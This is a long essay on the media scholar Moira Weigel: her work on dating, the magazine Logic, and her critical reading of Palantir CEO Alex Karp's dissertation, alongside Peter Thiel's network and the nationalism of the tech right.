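# Moira Weigel on Palantir, the Tech Right and the Ideology of Silicon Valley

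## Moira Weigel's career and the ideas she works with

Moira Weigel is a scholar of literature and media at Harvard University. She writes about the work people do in the technology industry, how its products reorganize trade and private life, and the political ideas of the people who run it. Her best-known writing on those political ideas is a 2020 essay about the doctoral dissertation of Alex Karp, chief executive of the data analytics company Palantir. She came to the subject after working in comparative literature and writing a history of dating.

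Weigel earned a BA at Harvard in 2007, an MPhil at Cambridge in 2008 and a PhD in comparative literature and film and media studies at Yale in 2018. Her Harvard University page lists German, French, Spanish and Mandarin Chinese as her working languages. German was useful for her work because Karp wrote his dissertation in it. She held fellowships at the Harvard Society of Fellows, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology. She also taught media and communication at Northeastern University. In 2024 she joined Harvard's faculty, where she is an assistant professor of comparative literature, on leave for the 2026–27 academic year.

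### From dating to technology

Weigel's first book, *Labor of Love: The Invention of Dating* (2016), came out when magazines were regularly announcing that phones and apps had killed romance. She responded with a largely economic account of dating. In *Moira G. Weigel ’07 on the “Tinder Apocalypse”*, a 2018 interview in The Harvard Crimson, she called the book a "feminist materialist history", meaning one that starts from who works, who gets paid and who depends on whom. Until women earned wages outside the home, they had neither the freedom nor the pressure to find partners on their own. Dating therefore emerged around 1900, together with new forms of consumer capitalism, and has changed with working hours ever since. Men in old films pick up their dates at six because that is when people got off work, and late-night texting reflects the loss of that fixed finishing time. She argued that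 sexuality, like jobs, has become more flexible and more precarious.

She means the "labor" of the title literally. The New York Journal of Books review of *Labor of Love* reports that she defines dating as courtship under free-market conditions and compares it to an unpaid internship. Ward (2017), in *Technology's Role in the Consumption of Love*, develops this argument. People in a market sell as well as shop, so daters have to cultivate a personality as if it were a product. The owners of bars and apps also do better when customers keep searching than when they find someone. Ward notes that the book is limited to the United States and mainly to white heterosexual daters, and that it offers no definitive critique of dating apps.

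Weigel resists technological determinism, the view that machines change culture by themselves. On her account, technology matters, but it works through the economic arrangements it enters. Ward takes the book to show that technology merely provides new avenues for what people have always done, which makes her sound more dismissive of technology than she is. In Harvard Gazette's *Tech has changed. Dating?* (2025), she pointed out that newspapers have carried personal ads for centuries, and that in the 1980s people filed videotapes of themselves in libraries where other members could search by trait. But she also said that phone apps took away much of the stigma of looking for a partner online, and brought open calculation into a part of life that the romantic ideal had kept free of it. She added that the apps sort partners by a logic "not unlike that of online marketplaces", which became the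 subject of one half of her later research.

Weigel seems to have drifted into writing about technology. In Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions* (2017), she recalled that she had started writing more about it "without really even noticing". Her research now covers two areas. The first is transnational marketplaces such as Amazon and Alibaba, and includes her 2023 report on Amazon's independent sellers. Her book in progress, provisionally titled *Third Party*, examines these marketplaces from the perspective of the merchants, software firms and investors who use them and who, she argues, help shape them. The second area is the history of exchanges between critical theorists and computer scientists or other practitioners, with particular attention to forms of conservatism and nationalism that many people assumed digital networks would weaken. This work includes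 the Karp essay and two articles, from 2023 and 2026, about hostility to "theory".

### Logic magazine

Weigel did much of her early thinking about the industry in public, as an editor. She founded the magazine *Logic* with Jim Fingal, Christa Hartsock, Ben Tarnoff and Xiaowei Wang. Accounts date its founding to either 2016, when the founders decided to start it, or 2017, when they published the first issue. In *hello world*, the opening editorial, all five founders write that they made the decision "last year", before Donald Trump won the presidency. The issue appeared in early 2017, in a print run of 500. Harvard Magazine reported that the editors paid for it out of their savings and that more than 60 percent of the money went to writers.

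In *Disruption*, the manifesto of the magazine Logic, the editors mocked both "technophobic scolds" who complain about technology from their iPhones and utopians who expect technology to fix everything. They found most reporting on the industry shallow and blamed working conditions, since publicists hand charming anecdotes about founders to underpaid reporters who must file by evening. They also professed affection for their subject ("Tech is magic"). They wanted to stop asking whether technology is good or bad and ask instead how particular tools work, who pays for them, whom they enrich or impoverish, and which futures they rule out. The magazine's name reflects this aim, since social scientists use "logic" for the rules by which a group operates and engineers use it for the rules that govern paths to a goal. In *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement*, Weigel told Leonard that they hoped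 to fill a gap "somewhere between TechCrunch and Jonathan Franzen", a start-up news site and a novelist known for his complaints about the internet.

*Logic* still took political positions. In the first editorial, the editors promised to fight Trump and argued that technology had helped produce him, through automation that dislocated his voters and social media that spread his rhetoric. Weigel told Leonard that the editors shared a set of questions and weren't promoting a particular position. But when Abdurahman and Wang (2022) announced in *Logic(s)* that they would take over the magazine, they credited its founders with "an anti-capitalist framework". The two descriptions are compatible, because asking first who profits from a machine already reflects a view of what matters about it.

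The founders also wanted to hear from people whom the press ignored. Before 2016, Weigel complained, a reader could have believed that about five people worked in Silicon Valley. The first issue carried a long conversation with an anonymous data scientist, and a later one an interview with an engineer at Amazon's cloud business. The book series grew out of the same interest. In October 2020 FSG Originals, an imprint of the New York publisher Farrar, Straus and Giroux, brought out four short books with *Logic*:

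- *Blockchain Chicken Farm*, by Xiaowei Wang, on technology in the Chinese countryside
- *Subprime Attention Crisis*, by Tim Hwang, on the fragility of online advertising
- *What Tech Calls Thinking*, by Adrian Daub, on Silicon Valley's intellectual sources
- *Voices from the Valley*, a collection of interviews with tech workers, edited by Tarnoff and Weigel

By the end of 2022 the magazine was hard to keep going. J. Khadijah Abdurahman and the co-founder Xiaowei Wang, who took over its leadership in January 2023, describe a mostly unpaid core team, constant worry about burnout, and no revenue except subscriptions. They renamed the magazine *Logic(s)* and presented it as the first queer Black and Asian magazine about technology. Incite, an institute at Columbia University, promised three years of support, and for a while the magazine grew. Logic(s) (2024) reported an average of 25 color pieces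 an issue, up from about eleven in black and white. Incite's *Logic(s) Magazine* now lists the partnership as a completed project, dated 2023 to 2025. In the note to Logic(s)'s *Issue 23*, the editors write that they left Columbia "by the skin of our teeth" and ask readers for donations and subscriptions. Issue 23 is the newest in the magazine's shop, so *Logic(s)* has continued after the partnership, though it seems to depend on its readers again, much as it did under its founders.

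### The Frankfurt School and ideology

The theory in Weigel's second line of research comes mostly from the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who studied how modern societies keep people dominated. The group was named after the city where its base, the Institute for Social Research, opened in the 1920s. Most members were Jewish and on the left, and they went into exile when the Nazis took power, many to the United States. They mainly wanted to understand why people who stood to gain from a freer society so often supported leaders and arrangements that harmed them. Max Horkheimer, who directed the institute, named the group's method "critical theory" in a 1937 essay. He argued that traditional theorists describe society from outside, as a physicist describes matter, while critical theorists describe it in order to help free people from domination and see themselves as part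 of what they describe.

Theodor Adorno, a philosopher and musicologist, was Horkheimer's closest collaborator. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, they argued that film, radio and popular music had become an industry that trained audiences to conform. Adorno also co-wrote *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), a study of the traits that might make ordinary Americans receptive to fascist propaganda. Weigel adapted its title for her 2022 article "The authoritarian personality 2.0".

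Ideology, in this tradition, is a set of ideas that makes a particular arrangement of power look natural or justified. It usually works better when it contains some truth. For example, a programmer on a six-month contract might be told that she is really an entrepreneur. This is partly accurate, since she may well have more control over her day than an office clerk has, but it also draws attention away from the fact that somebody decided her job should be insecure. A critic of ideology tries to explain both the real experience that makes an idea attractive and the interest it serves.

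### Palantir, Karp and Thiel

Palantir, founded in 2003, sells software that combines data its customers already hold. A police department may keep arrest reports, license plates and phone records in separate systems. Palantir's software converts these records into a common model of people, vehicles, places and events, with links between them. A detective can then look up a plate number and find the car's owner, the owner's addresses, and other people who have used those addresses. The software also controls which users may see which records. Companies use the same approach to track parts through a factory or supply chain. But Palantir became known for its work for American government bodies, including intelligence agencies, the military, immigration enforcement and several city police forces. Because of these clients, it attracts political argument that most database software companies do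 not.

Karp, Palantir's chief executive, studied law at Stanford and then social theory in Frankfurt, where he received his doctorate in 2002. He has called himself a socialist and a neo-Marxist. Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and later Palantir. He was an early investor in Facebook and spoke in support of Trump at the 2016 Republican convention. Weigel's essay starts from their odd partnership.

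### The Californian Ideology

Neither man fits easily into the standard account of what Silicon Valley believes. The British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named that account in the mid-1990s in *The Californian Ideology*, which describes a faith that combined the hippies' love of freedom with the "entrepreneurial zeal" of yuppies, the ambitious young professionals of the 1980s. Believers held two opposed visions of the future. In one, networks would create an "electronic agora" where everybody could speak freely and a gift economy would replace corporations. In the other, they would create an electronic marketplace where every skilled worker could become an entrepreneur and the state would wither away. Technological determinism let believers hold both visions without choosing, since machines would bring some kind of freedom either way. It also helped that both left and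 right disliked the state, the left for paying for weapons and the right for meddling in markets.

Barbrook and Cameron tie these beliefs to a way of working. Software developers and other specialists were well paid and had considerable autonomy, but they worked on fixed-term contracts with no promise of another. A belief in self-reliance made sense of both the autonomy and the insecurity. It also meant overlooking government support. IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the US Defense Department, and the internet depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years. Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired* magazine, which they treat as the movement's bible, accused Barbrook and Cameron of "a profound ignorance of economics". His criticism does little to weaken their history of public funding, which is the strongest part of their case. Their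 claims about what ordinary engineers thought are weaker, because their evidence comes mainly from magazines and gurus.

The historian Fred Turner later supplied much of the missing detail in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), which follows the circle around Stewart Brand from the late 1960s to the founding of *Wired*. Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* listed useful tools and books and where to find them. Turner separates two groups that people tend to lump together as "the hippies". The New Left marched and organized to change politics, while the people he calls New Communalists wanted to leave politics behind and build communities around shared consciousness and the right tools. He estimates that between 750,000 and a million Americans moved into communes from 1966 to 1973. Silicon Valley descends from the New Communalists. By Turner's count, about 80 percent of the items in the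 *Catalog* were books, so even the back-to-the-land movement was already dealing largely in information.

Barbrook and Cameron argue that industry absorbed the work of radical media activists after the state had crushed their movement. Turner rejects this story of co-optation. He told Sun in *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)* that Brand modeled his catalog on the outdoor retailer L.L. Bean and thought from the beginning that business was the best route to social change. The communes were racially segregated, and charismatic men dominated them. If Turner is right, the later alliance between *Wired* and the Republican politician Newt Gingrich can be explained without assuming that industry corrupted the counterculture, which contained some elements of a more hierarchical politics from the start.

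Turner also traces the hope for digital media further back, to the 1930s and 1940s, when many intellectuals, including Adorno, worried that broadcasting fixed a whole population's attention on a single leader. Later generations tried to remedy this by decentralizing the media to "give everybody a microphone", as Turner explains in The Book Haven's *Hippies, cyberculture, fascism*. He thinks the remedy failed, and that dispersed media can amplify a charismatic leader more effectively than radio did.

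Weigel inherited from these writers a picture of an industry that was liberal in its manners, libertarian in its economics and suspicious of the state. She accepts that this picture was once accurate. In her conversation with Leonard, she linked its collapse to a wider crisis of free-market politics. She also linked it to the experience of employees who had joined the industry to do good, then spent five years watching their friends' start-ups fail and "stepping over homeless people on the way to Twitter HQ". In her work on Karp and Thiel, she looks for what the industry's leaders came to believe instead. Barbrook and Cameron had already shown that Californian technology depended on government money while its leading advocates denounced government. Palantir also depends on government money, but its leaders are proud of this and defend their contracts in the language of nation and civilization.

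## Weigel's reading of Alex Karp's dissertation

Weigel published *Palantir Goes to the Frankfurt School* in the online journal of *boundary 2* in July 2020. She starts by asking how Karp and Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, could run a company together when their politics seemed to conflict. Karp calls himself a neo-Marxist. Thiel has complained about political correctness since he was a student, and many on the American right blame political correctness on "cultural Marxism", a conspiracy theory in which Marxist intellectuals, chiefly the Frankfurt School, infiltrated Western institutions to destroy Western culture. Journalists had speculated for years about Karp's dissertation, but nobody had published an analysis of it. Weigel read it and concluded that Karp had adapted critical theory in a way that removed the conflict.

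### Adorno on jargon

Karp took his central concept from Adorno's *The Jargon of Authenticity* (1964), which attacks the language of German existentialist philosophers, above all Martin Heidegger. For Adorno, jargon is elevated language that presents passing social conditions as permanent facts of human life. It has little to do with technical vocabulary, and his examples include plain words such as "encounter", "appeal" and "commission". German companies use the word for "commission", *Auftrag*, to mean a customer's order, and Adorno doesn't object to that. The word becomes jargon when a speaker's solemn tone makes it seem to mean more than it does, so that listeners feel and accept something without examining what he said.

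Weigel's main example is Heidegger's claim that the real housing problem is that mortals must first learn to dwell. Adorno objected that people lose their homes for economic reasons, which could change. In his view, Heidegger turned their insecurity into a trait of human existence, so that nobody is responsible for it or can do anything about it. This also gives readers some consolation by making their insecurity sound profound. Adorno thought this was politically dangerous, because people who find their identity in the conditions that dominate them may come to defend those conditions. He analyzed jargon to recover the real need behind it.

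### What Karp changed

Karp (2002), in *Aggression in der Lebenswelt* ("Aggression in the Life-World"), set out to turn Adorno's observations into a tool for sociologists. The "life-world" is the stock of shared assumptions that people rely on in everyday communication. Karp begins by noticing that some statements, which he calls jargon, relieve people's drives because they are obviously irrational. The speaker professes loyalty to the rules of his culture while expressing a wish those rules forbid. Nobody punishes him, and he becomes more attached to his group.

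Karp found Adorno's version too impressionistic to use, and described it as a reservoir for Adorno's poetry. To make it systematic, he turned to Talcott Parsons, an American sociologist who explained social order by the norms that people absorb as they grow up. In Parsons's account of aggression, a child who feels insecure, or who sees a sibling getting more love, becomes angry with his parents but may not show it, and later directs the anger at a scapegoat outside the family. Karp thought this account useful but watered down. Parsons treats aggression as a by-product of upbringing and a breach of norms, so he has little to say about a society in which aggression has itself become the norm. Karp took the stronger idea of a destructive drive alongside the sexual one from Freud.

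With these additions, jargon acquires what Karp calls a "double function". It helps people adapt to social pressures, and it gives them extra room to act without regard for society's rules, usually at the expense of outsiders. The typical outsider is what the sociologist Georg Simmel called the stranger, someone who arrives from elsewhere and stays. He irritates the locals partly because he can see that their customs are mere conventions. By shutting him out, the speakers of jargon confirm to each other that they belong. Karp acknowledges the risk of his translation on the first page of his introduction, where he warns that anyone who gives up Adorno's premises may lose the critical force of the argument.

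### Brede, Habermas and the question of supervision

Karp's interest in drives came from Karola Brede, a social psychologist at the Sigmund Freud Institute in Frankfurt. For years the press had reported that he wrote the thesis under Jürgen Habermas, the most famous philosopher of the Frankfurt School's second generation. Weigel corrected this, and the title page supports her, listing Brede and Hans-Joachim Busch as the examiners. The correction matters for her argument because Habermas had moved away from psychoanalysis in the 1970s, and Brede had criticized him for underrating unconscious aggression.

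Michael Steinberger published a biography of Karp, *The Philosopher in the Valley*, in 2025. In *All your data belongs to us*, a review of the book, the journalist James Vincent (2025) writes that Habermas turned down a request to be the second reader of Karp's thesis. Karp told Steinberger that Habermas had been his adviser for a while, and that he couldn't understand why Habermas now played this down.

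Karp gave his own version in *My Time with Jürgen Habermas, Europe's 'Last Intellectual'* (2026), which Politico published after Habermas died in March 2026. Die Welt published a German essay by Karp about the same years that month. He recalls several years in Habermas's colloquium and dozens of meetings, after which he submitted a draft of about forty pages. On August 10, 2000, Brede faxed him a three-page letter in which Habermas criticized the draft in detail and declined to continue as adviser. By Karp's account, Brede then stepped in, and Karp received his doctorate on November 14, 2002.

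The accounts agree that Habermas neither supervised nor examined the finished thesis. The claim that he was ever formally Karp's adviser rests on Karp's word, and Karp quotes only two sentences of Habermas's letter. Karp probably also makes Brede's involvement sound later than it was, since he and Brede published an article together in 1997 and his chapter on Parsons appeared in 1999 in a volume she edited. One of the quoted sentences supports Weigel's account of the intellectual divide. In it, Habermas asked how Karp's conception differed from that of Parsons, who held that drives matter to a sociologist only once culture has interpreted them, a point on which Karp had sided with Brede.

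### The Walser speech

Karp needed a real example of jargon. He first wrote about Rainer Werner Fassbinder's film *Martha*, in which a sadistic man torments his wife, but the husband's brutality made it hard to concentrate on language. Then, in October 1998, the novelist Martin Walser accepted the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in St. Paul's Church in Frankfurt. In the 1960s Walser had been a left-wing writer who insisted that Germans were collectively responsible for Auschwitz. In his speech, he complained that intellectuals confronted the country with its shame every day. He objected to the use of Auschwitz as a "moral cudgel" and said that conscience was a private matter. The audience gave him a standing ovation, but Ignatz Bubis, the president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, did not join in. The next day Bubis accused Walser of "intellectual arson".

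Brede analyzed the speech and a four-hour debate the two men held afterwards. She found that Walser had relieved his listeners of the awkwardness they felt about Auschwitz and let them feel daring instead. He avoided openly antisemitic language, but his "we Germans" excluded German Jews, and she concluded that he had sided with antisemites.

Karp uses much the same technique, following the pronouns in Walser's speech. Walser begins by talking about a "he", the man chosen for the prize, who would like to speak about something beautiful but knows that people expect a critical speech. "He" becomes "I", and both soon merge into a "we" that includes the audience. In the speech, unnamed intellectuals want to hurt this "we", so hitting back counts as self-defense. Many critics asked which intellectuals Walser meant, or showed that his claims were false. Karp thought they had missed the point, because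 Walser was encouraging people to stand by what they already thought, not trying to persuade anybody.

Weigel says that Karp, unlike Brede, passes no judgment on any of this, and she finds the tone of his last pages forgiving. I think he does judge it, but only in passing.

Karp does write that the speech was "of course" not antisemitic agitation, and he supposes that Walser didn't understand what he was doing. But he also calls Walser's main complaint "simply false", says that Walser replaced justice with comfort, and hears old Christian reproaches against Judaism in Walser's contempt for ritual remembrance. Earlier in the thesis, he presents the speech as a model of how someone can use democratic language to exclude a group from democratic rights. He never combines these remarks into a verdict like Brede's.

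The thesis then ends abruptly, going from a sentence about taboos straight to the bibliography. Weigel finds this striking, but she also offers a simpler explanation, that Karp was writing in a foreign language and may have been in a hurry. By her count the thesis has 129 pages, while the other two sociology dissertations submitted in Frankfurt that year have 314 and 267. Haste seems likely, because near the end Karp left a row of dots in place of the French writer Bernard-Henri Lévy's first name and started a numbered list with only one item. He may not have meant much by leaving out a conclusion.

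### Weigel's conclusions

Weigel draws several conclusions from this reading, some much better supported by the text than others. The best supported is that Karp gave up the Frankfurt School's aim of freeing people from domination. Adorno studied jargon to recover the needs it distorts, while Karp says openly that he wants an analytical concept, and he comes close to admitting the change when he warns about lost critical force. Weigel thinks this solves the puzzle about Thiel, since a neo-Marxism with almost no Marx left in it can coexist with nationalism. She overstates this a little. Karp barely develops Adorno's point about Heidegger, but he does still write that jargon distracts people from the unequal economic conditions that leave some of them without shelter.

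She also argues that Karp treated aggression as a timeless part of human nature, repeating the mistake Heidegger had made with insecurity. Karp gives this some support in *My Time with Jürgen Habermas, Europe's 'Last Intellectual'*, where he describes the thesis as being about "the human mind's instinct towards aggression". In 2002, however, he accused Adorno of the same mistake, of putting fixed human needs in the place of culture. He also spent a long section, which Weigel doesn't discuss, on the sociologist Helmuth Plessner, who traced Germany's political failures to the inward-looking piety of its Lutheran tradition. Karp may treat the aggressive drive as timeless, but he thinks the form it takes depends on a country's history.

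Weigel links Karp to Thiel by saying that both regard the desire to commit violence as a founding fact of social life, an idea Thiel learned from the French theorist René Girard. The resemblance is looser than she suggests. Karp rejects the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, which builds social order on self-interest, in favor of what he calls the "positive" tradition of sociology, in which shared norms hold a society together. In Karp's model, aggression strengthens bonds that norms have already created. Many readers of Freud believe something similar and have no sympathy for Thiel's politics.

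The Plessner section may be a better place to look for the origins of Karp's nationalism. In it, Karp argues that democratic institutions last only where the surrounding culture makes sense of them, which resembles his view in the 2026 essay that public debate needs national and cultural roots. But his views changed here too. In 2002, explaining Plessner, he equated pride in a nation-state with constitutional patriotism, which Habermas advocated and which means loyalty to a republic rather than to ancestry. By 2026 he was calling Habermas's vision "premature and misguided".

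When Weigel turns from the dissertation to Palantir's software, she argues by analogy. Karp looked for patterns in language that reveal hidden affinities between people and the hostility latent in them, much as Palantir's customers look for patterns in records that reveal hidden connections between people, some of whom may be dangerous. Weigel writes that Karp's version of jargon anticipates these tools, and that the thesis supplied an ideology for them. She doesn't claim that anyone at Palantir used the thesis to design anything, and she offers no evidence of it. The comparison is still a stretch. Karp studied one speech to find out why an audience felt united. He didn't try to identify individuals or predict what they would do, which is what a police department wants from its data.

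Weigel's last conclusion, that data analytics can itself be a kind of jargon, does not depend on Karp's dissertation. Suppose a lender trains a machine-learning system, software that finds patterns in past examples, on records of zip codes and mortgage defaults. People in one zip code have defaulted more often, so the system recommends turning down the next applicant who lives there. The calculation ignores why they defaulted, and the lender may never learn that the zip code decided the matter. The system treats the neighborhood's history, including any discrimination in it, as a fact about the applicant, and lenders who act on such predictions carry that history into the future. Because the cause is left out, the result looks like a given, as it did when Heidegger wrote about housing. Weigel adds that anyone who reads the figures as history can see that the predictions need not come true.

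The analogy captures the loss of history well, but it fits the other half of Adorno's account less well. In that half, people speak jargon willingly because it consoles them and makes them feel that they belong, whereas a rejected applicant gets no such comfort from a credit decision. Weigel says only that one could describe data analytics this way, and that modest claim is useful.

### Steinberger, Vincent and Gurr

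Steinberger calls Weigel's reading "strained and implausible". Vincent replies that Steinberger has missed the point, because the thesis matters for the "analytical but ahistorical" cast of mind it reveals, not for any likeness to data analytics. This defends less of the essay than Vincent implies. Weigel does assert a likeness, so Steinberger is objecting to something she wrote. "Ahistorical" is also an odd description of Karp, who complains that mainstream sociology understates history's role in the making of meaning. "Analytical" fits much better, because Karp plainly wants, throughout the thesis, to turn Adorno's impressions into a working instrument. The text supports this continuity with his later career better than any other.

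The literary scholar Jens Martin Gurr, in *Alex Karp, Palantir and „Dual Use“ in the Humanities* (July 2026), agrees with Steinberger that Weigel overstates the link to software. He thinks she also missed Karp's use of Hegel, which he considers more important. Hegel's term *Aufhebung* means canceling, preserving and raising up at once, so that two opposed things survive in a higher unity. In 2009 an interviewer asked Karp how Palantir could use large amounts of data and still protect civil liberties. He answered, "Remove the contradiction and move forward." At the Munich Security Conference in 2018 he said that *Aufhebung* had strongly influenced him and Thiel. In a 2022 company video he spoke of dissolving the contradiction between data protection and the fight against terrorism in "a Hegelian way". Gurr believes that Karp developed this pattern of argument in his dissertation.

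The interviews are good evidence of how Karp defends Palantir, and better evidence than anything Weigel has for her claim about software. The dissertation is weaker evidence of where he got the habit. In most of the passages that Gurr lists, Karp uses *aufheben* as an everyday German verb, for instance when he writes that Walser lifted his listeners' fear bit by bit. In the introduction, Karp says that his definition of aggression builds on the contradiction between Parsons and Adorno rather than dissolving it. Where contradictions do seem to disappear in the dissertation, it is usually because jargon makes something unattainable look real.

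This also makes the thesis a guide to Karp's own later language. Unpopular Front's *Habermas's Bastards* (2026) reads Karp's essay on Habermas this way and finds abstract wording that hides aggressive impulses, "exactly what his thesis diagnoses". The same test could apply to his claim that Palantir dissolves the conflict between security and privacy. Even with the software's access controls, somebody has to decide how much each officer may see, and claiming that the conflict is gone makes that decision easier to overlook.

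## Thiel's network, Palantir's nationalism and the tech right

In her essay on Karp, Weigel explained his partnership with Thiel by the ideas they shared. When she later reviewed *The Contrarian*, Max Chafkin's 2021 biography of Thiel, for *The New Republic*, she focused instead on the people Thiel knew. "What matters about Peter Thiel is whom he connects," she wrote. She regards Thiel as the best-known figurehead of Silicon Valley's culture wars. Those culture wars produced the tech right, meaning the founders, investors and engineers who reject the social liberalism long associated with the industry and support nationalist or conservative politics.

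### From The Stanford Review to Trump

Thiel arrived at Stanford in the mid-1980s, when conservative donors were paying for student newspapers, clubs and conferences to counter liberal influence on campuses. In 1987 he co-founded *The Stanford Review* with grants from the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, which supported similar papers across the country. The *Review* raised more money by writing to wealthy alumni about new classes it presented as scandalous, on subjects such as Black hair.

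In 1995 Thiel and David Sacks, a fellow *Review* alumnus who later advised Trump, published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on multiculturalism at Stanford. Their publisher was the Independent Institute, a conservative think tank, and the John M. Olin Foundation gave $40,000 to publicize the book. Thiel and Sacks soon had op-eds in *The Wall Street Journal* and appeared on Pat Robertson's television show. Weigel argues that by then, complaining about liberal colleges had become a recognizable career.

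Student provocateurs at Dartmouth and Cornell had the same backers as those at Stanford, but Stanford also had venture capital firms on the far side of its golf course. In 1998 Thiel gave a talk on campus and met Max Levchin, the engineer who later wrote PayPal's fraud detection software. All but one of the men in *Fortune*'s 2007 photograph of the "PayPal Mafia" had attended Stanford or Levchin's university, Illinois. Members of the group started the investment firm Founders Fund in 2005 and made billions from it.

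Thiel then used this money and these contacts in politics. At a conference in 2010 he ran into Chuck Johnson, a student who went on to write for the right-wing site Breitbart. Johnson later introduced him to Breitbart's technology editor, Milo Yiannopoulos, and in 2017 brought disaffected Google employees to Thiel's house. Thiel gave $300,000 to the 2016 campaign of Josh Hawley, a former *Stanford Review* contributor who was running for attorney general of Missouri, and donated again when Hawley ran for the Senate. After Trump's victory Thiel joined the transition team. According to Chafkin, Thiel's main link to the White House was Steve Bannon, who had run Breitbart.

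Weigel thinks that Thiel approaches politics and investment in the same way. A venture capitalist expects nearly all his bets to fail, but one company that grows worldwide can pay for the rest. Most of a campus provocateur's stunts likewise achieve nothing, but they do him little harm because the classmates who dislike him already did, and a single success can win him a national platform. Even hostile coverage helps him. When Palantir went public in 2020, Bloomberg ran a menacing headline telling readers that the company knew everything about them. Weigel points out that this made Palantir look more powerful than it was, which may have helped its share price. She includes writers like herself among those whose fascination with Thiel may serve him.

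Weigel contrasts Thiel's circle with the one around Stewart Brand and his *Whole Earth Catalog*. Brand's network mixed military and industrial researchers with hobbyists and commune dwellers, and promoted free expression and new communities. The PayPal group shared some of its libertarian leanings and invested in companies whose leaders admired Brand. But the PayPal members came together in a campaign against identity politics, and Thiel was "a finance guy who got to pick the engineers". Turner found that Brand had believed in business from the beginning, so the two networks differed more in politics than in their attitude to money.

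Weigel explains well how Thiel got his start and gained influence, but less well why he used that influence to support the right. LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman was Thiel's friend at Stanford and belonged to the PayPal group, yet he became a major donor to the Democratic Party. Since the two men shared many connections but took opposite sides, those connections alone can't explain Thiel's politics.

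### Girard and Thiel's reading

In 2020 Weigel argued that Thiel took his view of violence as basic to social life from René Girard, who taught at Stanford. Girard held that people learn what to want by imitating one another. This makes them rivals for the same things, he argued, and the rivalry spreads until the group makes peace by uniting against a scapegoat, an innocent victim whom its myths later portray as guilty. Thiel has often cited Girard, and in 2006 his foundation set up an institute to promote Girard's work.

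In the review, Weigel asks who cares what Thiel thinks about Girard, except insofar as seeming intellectual has helped his reputation. She warns that professors who want to feel relevant can get excited because a billionaire reads Girard or because his friend wrote a dissertation on Adorno. By discussing such ideas at length, she argues, they keep a handful of men at the center of every conversation and let them pick the subject. The warning applies to her own essay on Karp, which is mostly about that dissertation.

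Geoff Shullenberger reviewed the same biography in *The Scapegoat*, which First Things lists and the blog Thingfinder excerpts. He faults Chafkin for saying little about Thiel's Christian faith or about Girard, while Weigel counts Chafkin's limited interest in theory as a strength. Shullenberger also argues that Chafkin makes a scapegoat of Thiel by treating his views as heresies to denounce. The complaint about neglect is fair, because readers can't judge ideas that a biographer barely describes. The charge of scapegoating is weaker, because Girard's scapegoat is an arbitrary victim and Chafkin criticizes Thiel for things that he did.

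In the 1990s Paul Leslie and Thiel belonged to a reading group of about ten people that Girard led in a trailer on the Stanford campus. In *From Philosophy to Power*, Leslie finds the attempts to blame Girard for Thiel's right-wing politics unconvincing. Girard explicitly rejected the idea that humans are inherently violent, and after the attacks of September 11 he called for a renewed liberalism. Leslie traces Thiel's darker view to Robert Hamerton-Kelly, the campus minister who organized the group, and to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and later a Nazi, who defined politics as telling friends from enemies. If Leslie is right, Weigel described Thiel's belief about violence correctly, but that belief comes less from Girard than Thiel maintains.

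Leslie still thinks that Thiel's reading, however selective, shaped his worldview. His best evidence is "The Straussian Moment", a 2004 conference paper by Thiel. It argued that Enlightenment liberalism had left the West unable to defend itself, and called Islam its "providential enemy". By 2023 Thiel was saying that he no longer feared Islam and that the real enemy was China. Leslie infers that Thiel needs an enemy more than he needs any particular one, and that he thought this way before he read Schmitt. This is partly guesswork, but the change of enemy is on the record. If Leslie is right, Schmitt gave Thiel reasons for a hostility he had already formed in the campus wars, which supports Weigel's later position.

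But Thiel's reading also brought him connections. He paid for the 2004 conference, joined Hamerton-Kelly in inviting Girard, and funded the published proceedings through his hedge fund. Leslie also credits him with introducing J. D. Vance to Girard's ideas. Vance has written that the theory of the scapegoat made him reconsider his faith and resolve to stop scapegoating. In 2024, as the Republican candidate for vice president, he helped spread a false story that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating their neighbors' pets. Girard's theory gave Vance and Thiel something in common, though it plainly didn't dictate Vance's politics. Weigel allows for such a bond at the end of her review, where she proposes to follow Thiel's ideas to the places where they have become "a kind of social glue".

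Ideas can also make self-interest look like principle. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* quotes a lecture in which Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science. His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel may well believe this, but whether or not he does, an investor in technology benefits when people see its critics as enemies of God. That is reason enough for a critic of ideology to read him.

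### The language of nation and civilization

Palantir's leaders use patriotism in a similar way. Weigel's essay on Karp describes how they defended the company's contracts with the military, police departments and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) when journalists, protesters and some of their own employees objected. They used the language of "nation" and "civilization" rather than apologizing or playing the work down. At Davos in January 2019, Karp called technology companies that refuse to work with the American government "borderline craven". That July, Thiel told the National Conservatism Conference that Google was "seemingly treasonous" for doing business with China.

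Weigel notes that this kind of talk suited Palantir's business interests. In 2016 the company had sued the Army for shutting it out of the bidding on a large software project, and in 2019 it won an Army contract worth as much as $800 million. But bad press doesn't fully explain the nationalism, since Thiel gave his paper on the endangered West a year after he co-founded Palantir, long before protesters gathered outside its offices. The company also grew out of the war on terrorism, when Thiel saw that software for catching fraudsters might help catch terrorists.

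Karp turned the defense into a program in *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. Gurr sees the book as techno-nationalist, asserting the superiority of Western civilization and calling for overwhelming American military deterrence and militarized borders. John Ganz, who writes the newsletter Unpopular Front, thinks it proposes something like a merger between the government and Silicon Valley, run by an engineering elite without public oversight.

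Ganz also thinks the book is terribly written, and he draws on Weigel's essay to ask why. Karp wrote a dissertation on how jargon binds a community together through aggression, then published a jargon-filled book about rearming the United States. Ganz wonders whether he did it on purpose. This is doubtful by Karp's definition, in which jargon lets people express a wish that their society forbids. Karp openly says in the book that he wants a more martial society, so jargon has little to disguise. Ganz himself admits that the rhetoric isn't stirring.

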